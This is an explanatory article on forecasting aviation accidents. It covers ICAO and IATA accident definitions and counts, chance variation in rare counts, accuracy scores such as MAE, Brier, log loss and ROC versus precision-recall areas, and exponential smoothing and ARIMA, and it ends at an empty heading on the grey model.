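# Forecasting aviation accidents: statistical, machine-learning and hybrid methods and how they are compared

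## What aviation accident forecasts predict

Aviation accident forecasting uses past records and present conditions to estimate how many accidents will happen, how harmful they will be, or how likely one is on a particular flight. Regulators use the estimates to decide where to direct money and inspections, airlines use them to monitor their own operations, and investigators and analysts use them to sort incoming reports. Statistical methods fit a few parameters to past counts. Machine-learning methods search many variables, and sometimes the text of reports, for patterns associated with bad outcomes. Hybrid methods combine two or more kinds of model, or data with expert judgement.

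The main difficulty is that accidents are rare. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counted about one accident for every 450,000 scheduled airline flights in 2025, and four fatal accidents worldwide. With so few events to learn from and test against, one method can easily look better than another by luck.

### Accidents, incidents and occurrences

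The standard definitions come from ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), the international rules for accident investigation. For an aircraft with people on board, an accident is an occurrence between the time anyone boards with the intention of flight and the time everyone has got off, in which at least one of these things happens:

- a person dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it, or from its jet blast;
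- the aircraft sustains damage that impairs its strength, performance or handling and would normally need major repair;
- the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

Whether an event counts as an accident often depends on the details of the definition. A serious injury includes any fracture other than a simple break of a finger, toe or nose, so an otherwise routine flight counts as an accident if a passenger breaks an ankle in turbulence. Damage to a single engine does not by itself make an event an accident, and neither do burst tyres or dents from hail or birds. Accident forecasts therefore mostly predict events in which nobody dies.

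An incident is any occurrence short of an accident that affects or could affect the safety of operation. A serious incident is one whose circumstances show that an accident was highly probable. ICAO adds that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), gives as examples a near collision that calls for an avoiding manoeuvre, a cabin fire, even one the crew puts out, and an aircraft running off the side of a runway.

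"Occurrence" is the broadest of these terms, and Annex 13 uses it without defining it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) defines an occurrence as any safety-related event, including accidents and serious incidents, that endangers an aircraft, its occupants or anyone else, or could endanger them if nobody corrects it. In practice the term covers whatever safety-related events people enter in aviation records, and some national files have a severity class for occurrences with no safety effect.

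Forecasters care about the less serious classes of event because they are far more common and because some are precursors, meaning events or conditions that tend to come before an accident. The European Union adopted its reporting law partly because safety-related incidents and deficiencies often precede accidents. How well a given precursor predicts accidents needs to be established case by case.

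### The main record systems

Four record systems recur in the research. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) keeps the *Aviation Accident Database & Synopses*, which covers civil accidents and selected incidents since 1962 in the United States, its territories and international waters. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, and now receives more than 10,000 a month, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes the European Central Repository as the central database of all occurrences reported to the authorities of its member states. The Flight Safety Foundation maintains the Aviation Safety Network, which has a curated list of airliner, corporate-jet and military-transport accidents since 1919 and a much larger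 open list that also covers light aircraft, helicopters and gliders.

These systems have gaps, and they also use different criteria for including events. According to NTSB guidance, the board investigates only selected incidents, and only those enter its database. ASRS contains only events that somebody chose to report. The ratio of incidents to accidents in either database is therefore a poor estimate of the ratio in actual flight operations.

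### Exposure and rate

A count of accidents cannot show whether flying has become safer, since the amount of flying changes too. Exposure is the amount of flying in which an occurrence could have happened, in flights, hours or airport movements (take-offs and landings). A rate is the number of occurrences divided by the exposure. ICAO, in the safety report it released in July 2026, counted 85 accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, so the rate was

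85 ÷ 38 million = 2.24 accidents per million flights,

which ICAO rounds to 2.2. The four fatal accidents give a rate of 0.11 per million, or about one in nine and a half million flights.

Flights are a better denominator than hours for accidents that happen during take-off, landing or handling at the airport, because a long flight has no more take-offs than a short one. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that the most common accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear events, runway excursions (an aircraft leaving the runway) and ground damage, most of which are of this kind.

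Accident files also often lack exposure data. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) merges 279,485 occurrences from national authorities, reporting systems and global compilations, but contains no exposure figures. Researchers who want to calculate a rate from it have to get traffic data elsewhere, usually from agencies that define their terms differently.

Even for the most closely watched part of aviation, large commercial aircraft, the totals depend on who is counting. The annual figures of IATA (2026) differ a good deal from ICAO's:

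| | ICAO 2024 | ICAO 2025 | IATA 2024 | IATA 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 | 54 | 51 |
| Accidents per million flights | 2.56 | 2.2 | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Deaths (IATA: on board only) | 296 | 387 | 244 | 394 |

ICAO's figures cover scheduled commercial flights by aeroplanes over 5,700 kg. IATA uses almost the same weight limit but also counts charter and repositioning flights, which should raise its total. Its injury and damage criteria tend to lower it. IATA counts damage only above $1 million or 10% of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower, and its criteria list fatal injuries but not serious ones, so a broken ankle would not qualify. Fatal accidents fell from ten to four in ICAO's count but rose from seven to eight in IATA's. A forecast of "fatal airline accidents in 2025" could therefore have been right by one count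 and badly wrong by the other.

What counts as an accident also changes over time. IATA has not adjusted its damage threshold for inflation since 2005, and acknowledges that its statistics now include less severe accidents because of this. In 2023 it widened the definition to include accidents that kill people on the ground or in other aircraft, and it has since restated its historical figures to match. A forecaster who combines figures from old annual reports would be fitting a model partly to changes in what IATA counts.

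### How much rare counts vary by chance

The simplest model of rare counts is the Poisson distribution. Suppose that each of a very large number of flights, n, has the same tiny chance p of an accident, and that an accident on one flight does not alter the chance on any other. The expected number of accidents is then μ = np, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is very nearly

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

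where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The distribution has only one parameter, μ, and its variance equals its mean. The standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter, is therefore the square root of μ.

If a country averages 10 accidents a year, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and the formula puts roughly 96% of years between 4 and 16. Counts of 6 one year and 14 the next are therefore both within the normal range for an unchanged risk. The standard deviation is a smaller share of the mean when counts are larger, falling from 32% at a mean of 10 accidents to 11% at a mean of 85.

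For example, the fall in ICAO's total from 95 accidents in 2024 to 85 in 2025 is well within chance, since the difference between two Poisson counts of that size has a standard deviation of about 13. The drop in fatal accidents from ten to four, which ICAO called "a significant achievement", could also be due to chance. If the underlying risk had been the same in both years, 14 fatal accidents would still split at least that unevenly nearly one time in five. The rise from 66 accidents in 2023 to 95 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025) is harder to attribute to chance. After allowing for the growth in traffic, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about one time in twenty.

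Regional figures are much noisier. ICAO reported that the accident rate in the European region rose by 9.85% in 2025, on 25 accidents. The standard deviation of a count of 25 is 5, or 20%, so the rise means very little on its own. Rates for smaller groups can swing even more. In IATA's table, the accident rate for turboprops in the Commonwealth of Independent States went from zero in 2024 to 64.86 per million flights in 2025 because of four accidents.

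If the underlying risk shifts from year to year, accident counts will vary more than the Poisson model allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. The ranges above are therefore closer to the least variation one should expect than to the most.

### Three tasks under one name

Researchers use "accident prediction" for three tasks that have little in common beyond the name.

**Count forecasting** estimates the number or rate of occurrences in a future period. *Forecasting aviation safety occurrences* (Flores, Rios Insua and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this as part of a national aviation risk management framework, which Spain has used. For each of 86 types of occurrence, from runway incursions to ground-handling events, the system takes the monthly numbers of operations and occurrences and produces a probability distribution for the count in a coming month, which gives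 an average and a range. National safety agencies and airlines use such forecasts to decide where next year's resources should go. The horizon, or how far ahead the forecast looks, runs from weeks to years. Over a long horizon, the number of flights is also uncertain and needs its own forecast.

**Severity prediction** estimates how serious an occurrence was, or is likely to prove, after it has happened. The inputs describe that one event. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, lists the fields that investigators send to ICAO, including aircraft model, phase of flight and occurrence category. Many models also use the written narrative. The output is a class, such as fatal or non-fatal, or a probability for each class. Kolomiiets cites the example of Omrani and colleagues, who trained injury-severity models on accidents in general aviation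 (broadly, private and other non-airline flying) from the United States, Canada and Australia. The natural users are investigators and analysts. European Union rules give investigation authorities access to occurrence reports so that they can decide which incidents need an investigation, and a model that ranks the reports could help them choose.

**Flight-risk prediction** concerns a single flight, before departure or in the air. The inputs are things the crew or the airline could know at that moment, such as the weather, runway condition, and the aircraft's speed and height on approach. The output is a probability or a warning for the airline, its dispatchers or the pilots. Flores and colleagues observe that most of the earlier literature is of this operational kind, with models for icing, turbulence, runway excursions and abandoned landings. Few of these models predict accidents themselves,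 because accidents are so rare. At the 2025 world rate, an airline with half a million flights a year would expect about one accident annually. Researchers usually predict a more frequent precursor instead, and the value of the result depends on how closely that precursor is tied to accidents.

Scores from different tasks cannot be meaningfully ranked against one another, as applying a rule that takes no skill to each task shows. In ICAO's 2025 figures, a flight-risk rule that predicts "no accident" for every flight is right 99.9998% of the time. A severity rule that classifies every accident as non-fatal is right for 81 of 85 accidents, or 95%. An annual count forecast that repeats the previous year's total of 95 is off by 10, or about 12%. Ranking these results would make flight-risk prediction look nearly perfect and count forecasting rather poor, although none of the rules contains any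 information about what makes flying dangerous.

The scores also describe different populations. A severity model is trained on accident files, which include none of the 38 million uneventful flights, so it cannot learn what separates a flight that ends in an accident from one that does not. It may link a certain kind of approach to fatal outcomes among crashes, but that is not evidence that such approaches cause more crashes. A count model uses only totals, so it cannot help a pilot decide whether to land.

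The expected number of fatal accidents is the number of flights times the accident rate times the share of accidents that are fatal. For 2025, this is 38 million × 2.24 per million × 4/85, which comes to 4. A regulator may well want a count model for the rate and a severity model for the share. But classifying individual accidents more accurately does not improve the forecast of the total by any fixed amount, because errors on single cases can cancel out or mostly fall in the same direction. Two methods can be compared fairly only if they predict the same outcome, over the same horizon, for the same set of flights or events.

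## Measures of forecast accuracy

The ranking of two methods may depend on the score used, even when both try to predict the same outcome for the same flights. Each score favors a particular kind of forecast, which is sometimes useless when accidents are rare. The choice of score also depends on whether the forecast is a single number, a probability distribution or a yes-or-no answer.

### Single-number forecasts of counts

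Let y be the number of accidents in a period, f the forecast, e = y − f the error, and abs(e) its absolute value. Six scores are common, and lower is better for all of them.

| Score | Formula | Forecast with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | mean of e² | the mean of the possible counts |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √MSE | the mean |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | mean of abs(e) | the median |
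| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | mean of 100 × abs(e) ÷ y | a value at or below the median, if no count is zero |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE ÷ mean size of the change between successive periods in the fitting data | the median |
| Theil's U | √(sum of e² ÷ sum of (y − previous y)²) | the mean |

Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one forecast that is off by 10 accidents adds as much to the mean squared error (MSE) as a hundred forecasts that are each off by 1. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so it is measured in accidents.

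The last column of the table matters because a forecaster who has a full distribution must choose which single number to report. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, explains that the best choice depends on the score, and concludes that it usually makes no sense to judge one single-number forecast by several scores. The practice is still common. For example, Flores and colleagues take the median of each monthly distribution as their forecast for Spain and report its MSE, MAE, MAPE and Theil's U. The median is the right choice for MAE, but the mean would have a lower expected MSE.

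With rare events the difference can be large. Take an airline that averages one accident every two years, so that its yearly count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5. The chance of a year with no accident is e^(−0.5), or 61%. A forecaster who always predicts zero is exactly right in those years, and over all years the average error equals the average count, 0.50. A forecaster who gives the true mean of 0.5 is never exactly right. The years without accidents contribute 0.5 × 0.607 = 0.303 to the MAE and the remaining years contribute another 0.303, for a total of 0.61. The useless forecast therefore has the better MAE. The long-run scores, with a third forecaster who repeats last year's count, are:

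| | Always 0 | Always 0.5 | Repeat last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| MASE | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| RMSE | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Theil's U | 0.87 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

RMSE and Theil's U rank a forecast of the true mean first, so *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends RMSE over MAE for series with many zeros. However, researchers who forecast intermittent demand, such as orders for rarely needed spare parts, face the same problem, and *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) found that they have no generally accepted error measure.

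MAPE cannot be calculated in this example, because it divides by the count, which is zero in most years. Some software drops those years, which produces a misleading score that is worse than none. Among the years that remain, always forecasting one accident gives an average error of about 12%, against 56% for forecasting the true mean, so a forecaster who doubles the real risk appears far more accurate. Where zeros are very unlikely, MAPE instead favours forecasts that are too low, because their error cannot exceed 100%, while the error of a high forecast has no limit. For a Poisson count with mean 10, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is 9.

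Because of such problems, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) proposed scaled errors such as MASE as the standard. MASE can be calculated when the data contain zeros, unless the count never changes during the fitting period, and it can be used to compare forecasts for large and small countries. But it is a multiple of MAE, so it also favours a forecast of zero.

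The Theil's U in the table, known as U2, compares a forecast with the simplest baseline, repeating the last value. It is below 1 when the forecast is better than that baseline and equals 1 when it is no better. Readers need to check which version a study uses because, as The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil's Inequality Coefficients* explains, another statistic, U1, has the same name. U1 always lies between 0 and 1, and it is misleading when forecasts are close to zero. In the Economics Network's example, one set of forecasts has smaller errors than another in every period, yet U1 is 0.96 for the better set and 0.50 for the worse one. U2 ranks them correctly, at 0.50 and 1.00.

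A U2 below 1 is not impressive on its own. Estima, which makes forecasting software, notes in its documentation that almost any reasonable method will score well below 1 on a series with a strong trend. The same is true of many series with no trend.

### The limit that chance sets

Suppose a country averages 10 accidents a year and a forecaster knows this rate exactly. The best forecast is 10 every year. Its expected MSE is the Poisson variance, 10, its RMSE is the standard deviation, about 3.2 accidents, and its MAE is 2.5. More data or a better algorithm cannot reduce these errors, because the rate is already known. Only information that separates riskier years from safer ones in advance could reduce them. *How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?* makes the general point that forecasters can in principle avoid bias but cannot avoid all error, because data contain randomness.

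For a forecast f of a Poisson count with mean μ,

expected MSE = μ + (f − μ)².

The first term of the expected MSE comes from chance and the second from error in the estimated rate. A forecast of 12 accidents when the true rate is 10 has an expected MSE of 10 + 4 = 14 and an RMSE of 3.7. The 20% error adds only about half an accident to the RMSE, so methods that give quite different estimates of accident risk can have similar scores.

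Short test periods make accuracy even harder to judge. Over five test years, the MSE of the forecaster who knows the true rate has a standard deviation of about 6.5 around its expected value of 10. MSEs within one standard deviation of that value correspond to RMSEs from 1.9 to 4.1. If a study reports an RMSE of 2.5 over five such years, the result is probably due to luck or to information from the test years leaking into the model, not to a forecaster that beats the limit.

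The limit also affects how to interpret Theil's U. The baseline forecast, which repeats last year's count, has an expected MSE of 20, twice the limit, because both years' counts vary by chance. A forecaster who knows the true rate therefore has a U of √(10/20) = 0.71, and a simple average of the previous five years has a U of 0.77. On a stable series, an elaborate model with a U of 0.8 is less accurate than that simple average.

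### Forecasts stated as distributions

A forecast can give a probability for every possible count instead of a single number. The simplest check of such a forecast is coverage, the share of observed counts that fall inside the stated intervals. About 90% of counts should fall inside 90% intervals. Flores and colleagues plot coverage against the stated level for many levels, so a sound forecast follows the diagonal.

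Coverage shows whether intervals contain the actual count as often as they should, but not whether they are narrow enough to be useful. An interval of 0 to 1,000 accidents will never miss. A forecaster could even reach exactly 90% coverage by giving enormous intervals in nine months out of ten and an impossible one in the tenth. Studies should therefore also report the width of the intervals. When counts are small, it may be impossible to match a target coverage exactly, because counts are whole numbers. With a mean of 0.5 accidents a year, the interval "zero" covers 61% of years and "zero or one" covers 91%, and no interval has coverage between those two figures.

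Agencies can also use the intervals for monitoring, raising an alarm whenever a count falls outside its interval. The stated level then determines how many false alarms to expect. If an agency used 90% intervals for all 86 occurrence types in the Spanish system, it would get eight or nine alarms in an average month even if the underlying risk had not changed.

Two other scores judge the whole distribution. The logarithmic score is

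log score = −ln(probability that the forecast gave to the observed count).

Lower scores are better in this form, although some authors omit the minus sign, which makes higher scores better. In the airline example, the true Poisson distribution gives a probability of 0.61 to a year without accidents and 0.30 to a year with one, so the scores are 0.50 and 1.19. A forecaster who declares accidents impossible scores a perfect 0 until the first accident, when the score becomes infinite. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), on disease counts, warns that a forecaster can get an infinite score by mistake. If a forecast consists of simulated outcomes and none of them matches the observed count, the forecast has in effect assigned that count zero probability.

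The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes account of how close the forecast came. For counts it has the form

CRPS = Σ (F(k) − H(k))², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

where F(k) is the stated probability of k accidents or fewer, and H(k) is 1 if the observed count was k or fewer and 0 otherwise. When 11 accidents occur, a distribution centred on 10 scores better than one centred on 20, even if both gave the same probability to exactly 11. If the forecast is a single number stated with certainty, CRPS equals the absolute error. It therefore offers a direct comparison with MAE. In the airline example, a certain forecast of zero has an average CRPS of 0.50, and the true Poisson distribution has 0.34. Once the forecaster can state the full distribution, the useless forecast no longer wins.

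Both are proper scoring rules. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024), which deals with a similar problem of rare counts, defines a scoring rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Forecasters therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting something other than what they believe. Coverage lacks this property, as the example of enormous intervals shows.

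### Yes-or-no and severity predictions

A model that predicts "accident" or "no accident" produces four kinds of result: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). A positive is the rare outcome, such as a fatal accident. The standard scores combine the counts of these four results.

| Score | Formula | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all cases | being right about the common class |
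| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | flagging only the surest cases |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | flagging generously |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | flagging rarely |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | balancing misses against false alarms, one for one |

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) use two sets of 20 cases to show that accuracy can hide low precision. Their classifier has a recall and a specificity of 0.6 on both sets. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, accuracy and precision are both 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, accuracy is still 0.6, but precision drops to 0.33, which means that two out of three cases flagged as positive are actually negative.

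Accidents are a far more extreme case. Suppose that one flight in a million has an accident, and that a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Over 10 million flights, the results would be:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.9 | about 100,000 |
| No alarm | 0.1 | about 9,900,000 |

The detector catches practically all of the 10 accidents but also raises about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,000 comes before an accident. Its accuracy is 99%, lower than the 99.9999% of a rule that never raises an alarm. For half of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 99.9999%.

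The calculation follows from a general formula. If π is the share of positives,

precision = π × recall ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)).

Precision therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Researchers often balance their training data so that it contains as many accidents as uneventful flights. If they also test on balanced data, the detector above has a precision of 99%, compared with the 0.01% it would have in service.

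Whether 10,000 alarms per accident is too many depends on the action an alarm triggers. If the action costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of an accident is above C ÷ L. An extra check of the flap setting may meet this condition, but cancelling the flight almost certainly would not.

Severity models often have more than two classes. Researchers then compute precision, recall and F1 for each class against all the others and average the results. A plain average gives the class of fatal accidents the same weight as the class of minor ones, while an average weighted by class size can be high even if the model misses every fatal accident.

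### Scoring stated probabilities

Many models give a probability first and turn it into a yes or no afterwards. The Brier score judges the probability itself:

Brier score = mean of (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is q, the expected score for one case is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Only the second part depends on the forecast, and it is smallest when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper. Replacing the square by the absolute error would spoil this. The expected score would become q + p(1 − 2q), and for any event less likely than not, the best policy would be to state a probability of zero.

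Accuracy ignores differences between risks on the same side of its threshold. With the usual threshold of one half, a stated risk of one in ten and a stated risk of one in a million both become "no". Nearly everything an airline could learn from a flight-risk model lies in such differences. A proper score reflects them without a threshold, which is the main reason to prefer it for rare events. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 32 measures and classed both accuracy and F1 as improper at most thresholds that matter in practice. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was still the most common score at two of the conferences. Fewer than 15%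 of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used log loss, the logarithmic score for yes-or-no events.

The same work explains how each score weighs false alarms against missed events. Accuracy treats them as equally harmful. The Brier score averages the harm from wrong decisions over every possible ratio of one error's harm to the other's, weighting all ratios equally. Log loss gives more weight to extreme ratios, where one error is far worse than the other. The relevant ratios in accident prevention are extreme, but only a thousandth of the Brier score's weight falls on cases where the sensible threshold for acting is below one in a thousand. Flores, Schiff and colleagues propose versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over ratios the user finds plausible.

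Suppose the true risk is one in a million on each of 10 million flights, and one forecaster states it correctly while another states one in 10 million. Their accuracy is identical, and their expected Brier scores differ by less than one part in a million. Their total log losses are about 148 and 162, a gap that would be visible in a real test. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) also favors the logarithmic score where decisions concern unlikely events with a high impact. Some critics object to its unlimited penalty for calling an event impossible. That penalty seems reasonable in aviation safety, because putting the risk of a crash at exactly zero is a serious error.

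These scores need to be compared with a baseline, especially the Brier score, which can look good just because events are rare. In ICAO's 2025 figures, 4 of 85 accidents were fatal. Giving every accident a zero probability of being fatal yields a Brier score of 0.047, and giving each one the overall share of 4.7% yields 0.045. A severity model that scores 0.045 on those accidents is therefore no better than using the overall share for every accident.

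A forecast is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among flights with a stated risk of one in 10,000, about one in 10,000 should have the event. The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected events, where the expected number is the sum of the stated probabilities. A stricter check groups cases by stated risk and compares observed and expected events within each group. Good calibration alone is not enough, since a model that assigns the average risk to every flight is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish riskier flights from safer ones. Calibration is also hard to test when events are rare. With 10 accidents expected, the ratio has a standard deviation of 32% even if every probability is correct. At one accident per million flights, an airline with half a million flights a year would need 20 years to reach 10 expected accidents. Calibration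 tests are therefore much more practical for precursors than for accidents.

### The argument over ROC and precision-recall curves

Moving the threshold changes how many cases a model flags, and two curves show the effect. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, which is 1 − specificity. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers usually reduce each curve to the area under it:

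ROC area = ∫ recall d(false-positive rate)

precision-recall area = ∫ precision d(recall).

The ROC area equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The precision-recall area, which researchers often approximate by average precision, equals the share of positives for guessing. That share varies between datasets and would be one in a million for accidents among flights.

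Many authors hold that the ROC area misleads when classes are imbalanced. The false-positive rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of negatives, so when there are very many negatives, the rate can be low despite many false alarms. The detector in the example above has an ROC area of about 0.99, if the curve is drawn with straight lines through its single operating point, yet 9,999 of every 10,000 alarms are false. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that precision-recall plots show more accurately how a classifier will perform, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls the ROC area deceptive under severe imbalance. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for the same reason, and also rejects the precision-recall area. It instead measures recall while limiting the proportion of flagged cases that are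 false alarms.

The opposing case became much stronger in 2024. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) simulated classifiers of fixed skill on sets of 10,000 cases with 1, 9 or 99 negatives per positive. The median ROC area stayed the same, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. At the same point on the ROC curve, precision was 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. Adjusting the precision-recall area for the value expected from guessing, by subtraction or division, did not remove the effect. On this view, the precision-recall area depends on the particular data set as well as the model, whereas the ROC area describes the model alone. Van Calster and colleagues agree that there are "no grounds to call AUROC [the ROC area] misleading", but add that no value of it can show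 that a model is useful.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved how the area under the ROC curve differs from the area under the precision-recall curve. Both depend on the false-positive rate at the score of each positive case. The ROC area weights these rates equally, whereas the precision-recall area divides each by the share of all cases that score higher, so errors near the top of the ranking count for more. Class imbalance alone does not make either area the better measure, but they found 424 papers claiming that it does. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

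Suppose a model ranks 1,000 flights, two of which had accidents, and places those two 2nd and 501st. Moving the first up one place raises average precision from 0.25 to 0.50, while moving the other from 501st to 500th changes it by less than 0.00001. The ROC area rises by 0.0005 in either case. The first improvement is more useful if an airline can inspect only a handful of flights. An airline that wants to miss as few accidents as possible should not focus on the top of the list, and for this aim McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area.

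The example also shows that average precision is unstable when positives are few, since moving one flight by one place in the ranking doubled it. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves estimated from small, imbalanced samples are imprecise. It also cites an older result that if one model's curve lies above another's everywhere, both areas rank the two models the same way, so the areas can disagree only when the curves cross.

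The case for using the ROC area with accident models is strongest when a comparison spans several data sets. Precision-recall areas cannot be compared between a data set in which 5% of accidents are fatal and one in which 20% are. Within a single data set, there is good reason to report both measures. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) does this for a rare heart condition, using average precision to choose between models and the ROC area as a summary that does not depend on how common the condition is. Richardson and colleagues suggest a third option, the part of the ROC area where the false-positive rate is low. Their cut-off of 10% would be far too high for flights, as it allows a million false alarms in 10 million departures. An airline considering a warning system would learn more from how many alarms the system would raise in a year, and how many of the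 events it would catch, at the threshold the airline plans to use.

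## Forecasting accident totals from their own past

The simplest way to forecast an accident count is to extend the series of earlier counts, with no data on traffic, weather or aircraft. Researchers mostly do this with exponential smoothing, ARIMA, the grey model GM(1,1) or recurrent neural networks. All of these methods assume that past patterns offer insight into future ones, a premise that *Weather-Related Crash Risk Forecasting* (2026) states for road accidents. They differ in the kinds of pattern they can fit and in how many parameters they estimate.

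AirlineGeeks' *Aviation Safety Report Shows Higher Accident Count in 2024* (2025) gives ICAO's accident totals for commercial flights as 114 in 2019, 48 in both 2020 and 2021, 64 in 2022, 66 in 2023 and 95 in 2024. The worked examples use the five counts from 2020 to 2024 to forecast the total for 2025, when ICAO counted 85.

### Exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing moves the forecast part of the way towards each new count:

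next forecast = α × latest count + (1 − α) × previous forecast.

The smoothing weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the latest count has a weight of 50%, the one before it 25%, the one before that 12.5%, and so on. With α = 1, the forecast repeats the latest count, and with α near 0, it is close to a long-run average. Analysts usually choose the α that would have given the smallest squared errors on past data.

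With α = 0.5 and a starting forecast of 48 for 2021, the forecast for 2022 is also 48, because 2021 had 48 accidents. The 64 accidents in 2022 raise the forecast for 2023 to 0.5 × 64 + 0.5 × 48 = 56. The 66 accidents in 2023 raise the forecast for 2024 to 61, and the 95 in 2024 raise the forecast for 2025 to 78, which is 7 below the actual count.

The forecasts for 2022, 2023 and 2024 were also too low, because simple smoothing lags behind a rising series. Holt's method, a common extension, also smooths the yearly change and adds it to the level. With both weights at 0.5 and an initial trend of zero, it forecasts 94 accidents for 2025, which is 9 too high. Further extensions add a seasonal pattern for monthly data.

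The best α depends on how quickly the underlying risk changes. If the risk is constant and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the expected squared error is 2 ÷ (2 − α) times the Poisson variance. That is 1.11 times the variance at α = 0.2, 1.33 times at α = 0.5 and twice at α = 1. A low α therefore suits a stable series, but its forecasts take years to catch up if the underlying risk shifts.

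### ARIMA

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model has p autoregressive terms, d rounds of differencing and q moving-average terms.

Differencing replaces the counts with the changes between them, so 48, 48, 64, 66, 95 becomes 0, 16, 2, 29. The aim is a stationary series, meaning one whose mean, variance and correlation between values a given distance apart do not change over time. The analyst forecasts the changes, then adds them to the last known count to get forecast counts, which is the "integrated" part of the name.

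An autoregressive term makes each value depend on an earlier value. A moving-average term makes it depend on an earlier forecast error. With one of each, the model is

y(t) = c + φ y(t−1) + ε(t) + θ ε(t−1),

where y(t) is the count or change in period t, ε(t) is a random error, and c, φ and θ are constants that the analyst estimates from the data. Higher orders add y(t−2), ε(t−2) and so on. If φ is positive, a bad year tends to lead to another bad year, with an effect that fades gradually. A single moving-average term carries the effect of an error over to the next period only. In a differenced series this can still shift the level permanently, because the changes add up.

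ARIMA(0,1,1) without a constant gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing with α = 1 + θ.

*Aviation Accident Prediction Based on Auto-Regressive Integrating Moving Average Method* (2013) describes how analysts choose the orders in stages. They identify a trial model, estimate it, check its errors for remaining patterns, and repeat until the model is satisfactory. A test such as the augmented Dickey-Fuller test helps them decide whether to difference the series. They then plot the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the series and its own past at each lag. It drops to zero after lag q in a pure moving-average series but fades slowly in a pure autoregressive one. For the autoregressive series, the partial autocorrelation, which removes the influence of the lags in between, drops to zero after lag p.

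An information criterion can settle the choice between the remaining candidates. The most common one is

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L),

where k is the number of estimated parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability or probability density that the fitted model gives to the data. A lower value is better. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows the penalty at work on a series of autonomous-vehicle incidents. Adding an autoregressive term to an ARIMA(0,1,1) model raised ln(L) only from −163.00 to −162.98, so the AIC rose from 329.99 to 331.96 and the smaller model won. The winning model had θ = −0.954, which corresponds to α = 0.046. Each new count moves the forecast by less than 5% of the latest error, so this ARIMA model is close to a plain long-run average.

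Short series often give little basis for choosing between models. *Trend Analysis of Civil Aviation Incidents Based on Causal Inference* (2023) uses 27 yearly totals of Chinese incidents, from 1994 to 2020. Three ARIMA models passed the check for patterns left in the residuals, and ARIMA(1,1,0) had the best score on three information criteria. With so few totals, an estimated autocorrelation has to exceed about 0.38 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so moderate dependence between one year and the next could easily go undetected.

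### The grey model GM(1,1)

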